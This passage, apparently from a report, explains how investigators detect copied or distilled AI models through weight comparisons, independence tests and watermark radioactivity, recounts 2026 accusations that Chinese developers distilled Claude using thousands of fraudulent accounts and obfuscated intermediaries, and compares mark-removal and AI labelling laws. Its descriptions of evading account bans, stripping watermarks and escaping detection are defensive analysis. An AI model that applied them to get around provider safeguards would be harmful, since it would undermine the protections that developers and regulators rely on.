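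Other measures separate the two groups much better. One, AWM ("accurate weight matrix"), compares the weights in more detail instead of reducing each matrix to a single number. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which didn't include Pangu, it scored every unrelated pair below 0.01 and every known descendant above 0.99. An unrelated pair would therefore be much less likely to look suspicious, though a score midway between those extremes would still be hard to interpret.

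A similarity score means little until someone has measured how similar unrelated models are. *TokenPrint* (2026), which uses a different measure, found that unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.22. In its tests, the category with the highest average similarity was made up of models that shared no weights.

### Testing whether two models began separately

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate how likely a resemblance between two models is to arise by chance. Developers normally start training with random weights. The paper defines two models as independent if they started from separate sets of random weights, even if they were trained on the same data.

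The test relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of small calculating units in each layer. Rearranging the units together with their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training doesn't normally sort the units, so similar units in two independently trained models should share positions only by chance. A model made by retraining another one usually keeps the original's order.

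In the simplest version of the test, a program makes T copies of one model, shuffles the units in each copy, and measures how closely each copy resembles the other model. If k shuffled copies resemble it at least as closely as the original does, the p-value is essentially

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

The p-value is the chance of a resemblance at least this close if the models are independent. With 99 shuffled copies, it can't fall below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units appear in the same order in both models. With only ten units, the units of independent models would line up this way about once in 3.6 million cases. Real models have thousands of units in each of dozens of layers, so the evidence can be overwhelming.

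Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as the smaller Llama models, which made 210 pairs. The faster version found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). Developers had copied one of the related models from Llama 2 and then trained it on another 750 billion tokens.

The size of these p-values matters when investigators compare many models. A threshold of 0.01 would produce one or two false accusations by chance among the 141 unrelated pairs, but investigators can set a far stricter threshold and still catch the related pairs.

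The test also did not flag similar models that had been trained independently. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different data order. The p-values from the faster version of the test ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, which gave no reason to suspect copying.

They also tested miqu against Llama 2 and again got a p-value too small to represent. The result agrees with Mensch's account that Mistral had retrained Llama 2, but it doesn't show that Mistral did the retraining or which customer's copy leaked.

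The test gives exact p-values only for models with the same design, and it can miss a relationship that someone has deliberately disguised. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a more robust version that also works on models with different designs. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its results are not guaranteed to be true p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues published this work about five months before the Pangu dispute, so Honest AGI could have tried a stronger test than comparing standard deviations.

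A developer accused of copying a model can also use its own model's random starting weights to defend itself. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that these weights leave a signature that survives training. In its experiments, trained models still matched their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01, and so did every version saved during training. The developer could show investigators its starting weights and early saved versions, if it had kept them. The investigators would need to check that these were genuine, because the developer would be supplying them.

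Once investigators know that two models are related, they may want to know how much someone has changed the copy. Chen and colleagues measure this by comparing the main directions in the two models' weight matrices. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on a tenth of a small instruction dataset scored 0.976 against the original, and one trained on the whole dataset scored 0.889. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was retrained much more heavily, scored 0.184 against its base model. AWM gave all three a score of at least 0.998, so it can show that two models are related, but its score barely reflects how much retraining followed.

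Even an extremely small p-value doesn't show which model came first, because the test gives much the same result if both came from a third model. Release dates and training records can often settle that. The test also can't show whether the copying was allowed, which depends on the licence. It can't detect distillation either, because a model trained on another's answers can start from its own random weights.

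## Detecting models trained on another model's output

Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its weights. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it without permission.

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output, resembles recording a film from a cinema screen. The copier gets much of the original's value without ever obtaining the file, and encrypting the file doesn't help because the audience has to see the picture. But one recording captures a whole film, while a student may need thousands or millions of answers. The teacher's owner handles all of those requests, so it has a chance to notice the copying.

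Comparing two models' weights can't reveal distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Investigators instead look for the teacher's watermark in the student's output, or search the teacher's logs for requests from the student's developer.

### How a student picks up a watermark

With a green-list watermark, the last few words determine which words the teacher favours next. If "large" is green after "a very" and "big" is not, the teacher will write "a very large" unusually often. A student trained on its answers will learn to do the same, even if the student's developer doesn't know about the watermark.

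The habit is tied to those particular words. The green list after "a rather" is unrelated, so the student will show no bias toward it unless that phrase was also common in its training text. Most of the student's writing therefore carries little signal, and an ordinary watermark detector will usually miss that signal.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that developers could deliberately train a model to write watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues asked whether a model could also pick up a watermark by accident, from training on another model's watermarked output. They called this effect radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

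The researchers used Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They mixed marked and unmarked pairs in different proportions and trained an older model, Llama-1-7B, on each mixture. They then checked which words Llama-1-7B produced after phrases that were likely to occur in the marked text. The strength of the evidence depended on what the owner of Llama-2-chat-7B could see.

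| What the teacher's owner has | Marked share of the training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's word probabilities and the marked answers used to train it | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The student's written answers and the marked answers used to train it | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The student's word probabilities only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| The student's written answers only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

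The tests can detect such a faint signal because they use so much text. When the researchers had only written answers, they scored 600,000 tokens. A quarter of these would be green on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points, so a green share of 25.24% gives a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

Small mistakes in the test also become serious at this scale. The researchers' questions contained marked text, and a model's answers often repeat phrases from the question. Until the researchers excluded these repeats, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models trained on no marked text. In a real dispute, that would have looked like overwhelming proof against an innocent developer. With the repeats excluded, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

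The signal is much weaker when the watermark depends on more of the preceding words, because each combination of words then occurs less often in training. In one comparison, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding word and 0.04 with four. The published version of SynthID-Text uses four. In another test, further training on human-written text also weakened the evidence, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

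### Testing a student through its answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training a student model. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion weights on about 2,000 solutions to maths problems written by a model with 14 billion. The student's score on a school maths test rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%. All three watermarks they tried, including SynthID, carried over to the student, and the strongest result had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the watermark test needs the student's word predictions on the exact text used to train it, which a company investigating a rival will rarely have.

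*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. The investigator gives the suspect 1,900 problems, then calculates the direction in which the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make the suspect's answers more likely. The investigator repeats the calculation for text that the teacher model wrote using its real watermark key and for text it wrote using 999 decoy keys.

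All maths text pushes the small model in similar directions, so the investigator first removes the main directions found in answers from 43 unrelated models. What remains should match the real key more closely than the decoys if the suspect learned from the marked text. If d decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

p = (d + 1) / 1,000.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this test detected 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Even at this false positive rate, testing 165 models that were not trained on the watermarked output would give about a 15% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

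The new test also needs questions close to the student model's training data. With three preceding tokens and a 1% false positive rate, it detected 83% of one group of students when it used problems from the collection they had trained on, but only 10% with a different set of school maths problems and 4% with programming questions. It did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text carried the mark, or when the developer had trained the student further on unmarked reasoning. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's output.

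A developer who expects such a test can also try to defeat it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that student models could end up without the watermark and still keep what they had learned.

A developer can train a student model without giving it any of the teacher's text, by having the teacher score the student's answers and training the student to earn higher scores. An ordinary text watermark can't reach the student this way because the teacher passes on only scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) instead hides a signal in the scores, which gives the student a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems.

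### The accusations against Chinese developers

The public accusations of 2026 rested mainly on account and network records. OpenAI had begun raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reach its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News.

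Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. Some DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

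Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, made accusations against seven Chinese developers. It gave figures for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
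| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company.

The five figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of these produced training text. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Alibaba had also used Claude to help with its AI research.

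That same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six developers, five of them also on Anthropic's list, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. In written testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, though external data need not come from a rival's model. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral case, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic's own accusations are true.

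Anthropic responded by banning accounts, blocking requests and making some users prove their identity. When it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts before acting, instead of banning the accounts one at a time. These measures don't recover the answers a developer has already collected.

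The US agencies also advised companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This makes a false accusation harder to discover, because customers may not notice that their answers have got worse, whereas they would notice if the company closed their accounts.

### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's records may be very convincing to Anthropic, but it published its conclusions and examples, not the logs, so outsiders have to trust that it interpreted them correctly. Mistakes are easier to make because developers often share intermediaries. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an internet address alone could point to the wrong company.

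Logs also normally show only that someone obtained answers, not that they trained a model on them. SenseTime may be an exception, since Anthropic said it had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If so, those requests could be direct evidence of training, but they wouldn't show how much the student model had gained. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry.

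The agencies' advisory strengthens the main accusation because the agencies may have intelligence that companies lack, but at least one detail looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The error is a reason not to treat every item on the agencies' lists as established, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

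A watermark trace would be easier for an outsider to check, because an independent laboratory could repeat the test on the suspect model. But Claude's watermark can't have been the basis for Anthropic's accusations, because Anthropic announced it in August 2026, after all the campaigns it had given dates for. The watermark may also be of limited use against developers who mainly want Claude's programming skills, since code carries less of it than ordinary writing.

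As with planted answers, the laboratory would need proof that Anthropic had chosen its key before the dispute, because about one key in a thousand should match by chance at a threshold of 0.001. Anthropic could prove this by depositing a sealed copy of the key with a third party in advance.

A genuine match would show that text from Claude had reached the student, but not how, because the watermark is the same for every user. The developer might have used fraudulent accounts, bought conversations from a reseller, or collected Claude's writing from public websites. A service that secretly passes questions to Claude could also produce a match without any distillation, but its answers would carry the watermark at full strength, so an ordinary detector should be able to distinguish this from distillation.

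Logs and watermarks would be much stronger evidence together. If the teacher's owner has saved the answers it gave to suspicious accounts, it can test the student on those answers. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments, having the right answers lowered the detectable share of watermarked training text from 10% to 1%, using only the student's written output. A stronger signal on the saved answers than on similar watermarked text would also suggest that the student had trained on those answers. Several of the accused developers publish their models' weights, so a laboratory could use the more sensitive tests that need word probabilities. The teacher's owner would have to give the laboratory its watermark key and the saved answers, but wouldn't have to publish either.

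## Laws against removing marks and laws requiring them

A company that traces a leak can close an account or stop supplying a partner, but any further action requires legal backing. Copyright law let film studios and record labels sue people who broke or removed protection. The newer AI laws in Europe and California instead require companies to add marks, and mostly don't penalize people who remove them.

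### The copyright bans

In 1996 the members of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, agreed on two treaties on copyright in the digital age. Countries that joined had to provide legal remedies against breaking the technology that protects copyrighted works, and against removing information attached to a work, such as the owner's name. The US did this in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* calls the DMCA and similar European directives "sweetheart laws" that the music and film industries had lobbied for.

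The DMCA prohibits both breaking digital locks and supplying the tools to do it. These rules can apply even if nobody makes a pirate copy, so a Linux user who decrypted his own DVD to watch it could be breaking the law. The ban on tools mattered more to the studios because one program could unlock films for everyone.

The ban on removing copyright information is narrower. It applies only if the person removing it knows, or has good reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement, and it doesn't cover tools for removing it. The ban would therefore rarely apply to AI marks. For example, a student who strips the mark from an essay that Claude wrote may be deceiving a teacher but isn't helping anyone infringe copyright.

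### Who the lawsuits reached

The studios first tested the ban on tools against DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs. In August 2000 the court in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing the program and linking to sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the order the next year. Johansen, who had helped write DeCSS, was in Norway, where courts acquitted him in 2003.

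The order applied to a magazine with a known publisher and a US address. It did not remove the copies on other websites, and there is no sign that it reduced DVD copying. It was useful to the studios mainly as a precedent against companies, such as RealNetworks, that wanted to sell copying software openly.

Legal notices did even less to protect Blu-ray and HD-DVD. In 2007 the organization that ran their protection system, AACS, demanded that websites remove the leaked processing key. The key was a 32-character number, so anyone could repeat it in a comment or a picture. When the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts containing it, many users posted it in protest, and Digg stopped deleting it. The notices made the key famous, and they went to website owners, who had little to do with copying discs. The organization had to change its keys to protect later discs.

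From 2003 to 2008, record labels sued thousands of ordinary users for sharing music. Their investigators joined file-sharing networks, listed the songs each computer offered, and noted its internet address. An address identifies only a connection, so the labels then asked a court to order the internet provider to name the subscriber. As in DirecTV's campaign, most people settled for a few thousand dollars rather than pay a lawyer.

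The subscriber was not always the person sharing the music. A child, flatmate or neighbour might have been using the same connection. In one early case, the labels withdrew a suit against a woman in her sixties because her Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program she was accused of using. An internet address, like a mark on a film screener, identifies the registered holder, who may not be the person who shared the copy.

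The lawsuits' effect on copying is hard to tell. Soon after the suits began, fewer Americans told pollsters that they downloaded music, but some may only have stopped admitting it. File sharing remained widespread throughout the campaign. Anderson considers the copyright fight essentially over by 2010. By then, power had passed from the labels to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Spotify. Cheap and convenient legal music probably did more to reduce piracy than the lawsuits did.

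Business software is a more encouraging case. Anderson recounts that IBM decided in 1969 to rely on the law because technical protection would annoy customers and fail against clever thieves. In 1988 Microsoft and others set up trade organisations that brought cases against large companies using unlicensed software. Suing individuals over a few dollars wasn't worthwhile, but large companies had money and a reputation to lose. After courts had dealt with a few of them, large companies found unlicensed software much less attractive. Anderson gives no figures for the effect, and the need for regular security updates later gave companies another reason to pay.

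### What Europe requires of AI companies

The EU's AI Act starts with *providers*, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, which are the kind of target copyright owners found easiest to reach. Article 50(2) requires them to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule has covered new systems since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December.

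The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code, very short outputs, grammar corrections and translations from the marking requirement. Edwards points out that a company may still mark them. Anthropic's watermark on translations goes beyond the guidelines.

Companies can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June. It requires both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. IPTC notes that only C2PA currently meets the metadata requirement. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of 200 tokens or fewer doesn't need one.

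Each company must also offer a free detector, though a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of the detector. Detectors for plain text are less reliable, so the code lets companies restrict them for now to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and regulators. Anthropic's policy of admitting only approved organisations fits this exception.

Several of the code's smaller rules would help someone using a mark as evidence. A person who tests a file can ask for a signed certificate with the time and a digest of the file, which makes it harder to dispute later what was tested. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks, and a company that closes down must give its detector to the authorities.

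The code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn. Companies can agree on a standard way to pass queries between detectors, run a shared detector, add a public "signpost" to their content that shows which detector to use, or choose another equally effective method. A signpost is quick to read, but anyone who wants to remove it can easily check whether it has gone. The hidden watermark might still be there after the signpost is removed, and the code forbids signposts that weaken the watermark.

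The code's main weakness is that it sets no maximum error rate. Companies must test their marks against compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, and show that errors are low, but they can use their own tests until regulators accept common ones. Article 50 also requires reliability only "as far as this is technically feasible". Edwards concludes that Anthropic is not in breach just because removal tools exist. That is reasonable, since nobody can make a text watermark that survives every rewrite, but it also means a company can obey the law with a mark that many users could remove.

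Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) writes that authorities may reduce a fine for a company that follows the code, though following it does not prove compliance. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking, according to the European Commission (2026).

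### People the European rules leave out

Businesses that use AI have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. Text that a person has properly reviewed needs no label if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals don't have to label either. The European Commission's examples of private use include students who have AI write their homework and people who post deepfakes on social media for personal reasons, though other laws may still apply to them.

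The AI Act does not require online platforms to keep the marks on what their users upload, though the guidelines "strongly" encourage it. A platform can therefore strip the metadata from every picture, removing one of the code's two layers of marking, without breaking the Act.

Open-weight models leave another gap. The guidelines apply Article 50 to complete AI systems, even free ones, but not to a model released on its own. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately has no duty to add a mark either. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), from a human-rights group that works with video, warned that people spreading disinformation could use this route without obstacle. It recommended that developers build marks into the weights, that people who retrain the models preserve those marks, and that download sites check for them.

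The final code only encourages developers to mark at the model level. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, describes these requirements as softened from earlier drafts. WITNESS was right about the gap, but its proposal depends on marks that survive retraining.

### How California and China differ

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules. It applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirms that it does not cover text, although Edwards describes it as doing so. Providers must include a hidden mark that gives their name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, and they must offer a free detector.

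California relies more on the companies between the AI provider and the public. A provider that licenses its system to another business must require that business to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A licensee with its own copy of the system could still run it after that, but would be breaking the law.

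An amendment, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (AGORA, 2025), extends the duties to platforms and download sites from 1 January 2027. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard metadata and show it to users. They may not knowingly remove it if keeping it is technically possible. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks.

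The rule for download sites could make unmarked image generators harder to find, but it can't affect copies people already have. It also seems to do little about language models, because the required marks don't cover text. The rule applies only if a site knows that a system lacks the marks, and that knowledge may be hard to prove when the site hosts many models.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, far less than the largest European fines. Legislators were still revising the law in 2026. TechInformed reported that one bill would have removed the million-user threshold, and CalMatters reported that another would have stopped platforms from stripping metadata from files users download.

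The chairs who drafted the European marking rules called the rules "aligned" with California's, in a statement quoted by the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). That description is fair for images, video and audio, where both require hidden marks and free detectors. But Europe also requires marks in text, which California does not, and it has no equivalent of California's coming ban on platforms removing marks.

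China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025 and go further than either. Providers must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels that identify the provider and the item. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

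| Law | Who must add marks | Platforms | People who remove marks | Makers of removal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US DMCA | No general duty | May not supply tools for breaking locks | Liable if they knowingly help or hide infringement | Liable for tools that break locks |
| EU AI Act | AI providers | Encouraged to keep marks | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| California's Act | Large providers of image, video and audio systems | May not knowingly strip standard metadata from 2027 | No specific ban for individuals | No specific ban |
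| China's measures | AI providers | Must check for labels and inform viewers | Banned if malicious | Banned |

### Whether to ban removal

European companies that want to stop people removing marks must currently rely mainly on contracts. The code requires each signatory's terms of use to prohibit deliberate removal of metadata, with exceptions for purposes such as research and security audits. Signatories also may not sell or advertise removal tools. The draft that WITNESS commented on covered the removal of any kind of mark, but the final version mentions only metadata. A signatory can therefore comply without forbidding its customers to remove a text watermark by paraphrasing.

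Contracts bind only the people who accept them, and someone who copies Claude's text from a website may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Edwards found no clause in those terms that directly prohibits removing a watermark, though a ban on "bypassing" the company's protective measures might cover it. Anthropic could suspend the account of someone who makes a removal tool, or sue them for breach of contract, but she doubts it would want the bad publicity. She thinks a prosecution under a British law against supplying hacking tools would be difficult because prosecutors would have to prove intent.

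Companies now have to pay for marks while others can openly sell ways to remove them. A legal ban could target these sellers, who are easier to find than individual users because they advertise and take payments. It could also keep removal tools out of app stores, making them less convenient even if free versions remained online. DeCSS shows the limits of this approach, but people have to remove the mark from each AI text separately, so making removal less convenient could still preserve many marks.

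A ban on removing text watermarks would be much harder to define than a ban on breaking digital locks. Decrypting a DVD is a distinct act, whereas ordinary editing can remove a text watermark. Even stripping metadata can be routine, and Edwards does it whenever she posts Word documents online. An offence would also be hard to prove, because successful removal destroys the evidence of the mark unless the AI company has kept the original output.

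The DMCA also shows how such a ban can discourage research. It contained exceptions for encryption research and security testing, yet the threat of a lawsuit made the SDMI researchers withdraw their paper. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about weaknesses in the protection of electronic books. His employer sold a program that removed this protection. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company. Researchers without an employer's legal support had good reason to avoid studying copy protection.

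That would be a serious problem for AI marks, because regulators currently let companies test their own watermarks, and outside researchers can discover that a mark is weak only by trying to remove or forge it. Anderson adds that companies have used the DMCA and the European directives for purposes unrelated to piracy, such as stopping people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing their own devices. A broad ban on removing AI marks could similarly be used against someone who deletes metadata to protect a source.

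A ban limited to people who remove marks to deceive others, or who sell tools for that purpose, would avoid much of this harm. It would need to exempt research, whether or not the AI company approves of it. Even so, the authorities would mostly catch sellers and careless users. Fraud laws already cover many of the worst cases, so a separate offence would be most useful against people who profit from removing marks but don't commit the fraud themselves.

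### Whether marks should identify users

A mark that identified the user would help the police more than one that identified only the company, but European and Californian rules both discourage such marks, in different ways. The European Commission's guidelines state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, so companies should not process information about the creator for that purpose. A company that hid a customer number in every answer could not easily argue that Article 50 requires it.

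California requires a unique identifier but does not specify what it should identify. If a company numbered every picture and recorded which account had made it, it could use the number to identify the user. The public detector may not reveal information that could reasonably be linked to a particular user, so it would have to withhold the number. The company could still look up the account, and the police could ask a court to order it to.

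WITNESS proposed a clearer division, in which marks would have to record the tools and models used and the order of changes, but omit information that could identify a person unless it was strictly necessary or the user chose to include it. WITNESS argued that general data-protection law was not enough, because companies disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and countries without such a law may copy the European code. Under the final code, companies are to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the additional details they record, with similar exceptions, but recording the history of changes is optional.

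Identifiers could also help protect privacy. If a text carried its user's number, a company could trace a scam message without storing everyone's conversations, although most single messages would be too short to trace. But a company that can delete its logs after a month can't remove an identifier from a text that someone has published. Anyone who obtained the key could trace old texts years later, including those by whistleblowers and political dissidents.

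Provider records raise privacy problems. Anderson recalls that DRM let Microsoft see, through its licence server, every song a customer had played. The first draft of the European code required companies to log AI output "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version makes logging optional. Companies that choose to log may record only the output under this measure, and the code creates no general duty to keep prompts. These companies must also give users control over what is kept and delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

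These limits protect ordinary users, but they may leave investigators with a marked text and no record of who requested it. Hidden identifiers would help only if the account details were genuine. The developers that Anthropic accused of distillation used thousands of fraudulent accounts. An identifier hidden in Claude's answers would have led only to those accounts, just as an internet address led the record labels only to whoever paid for the connection.
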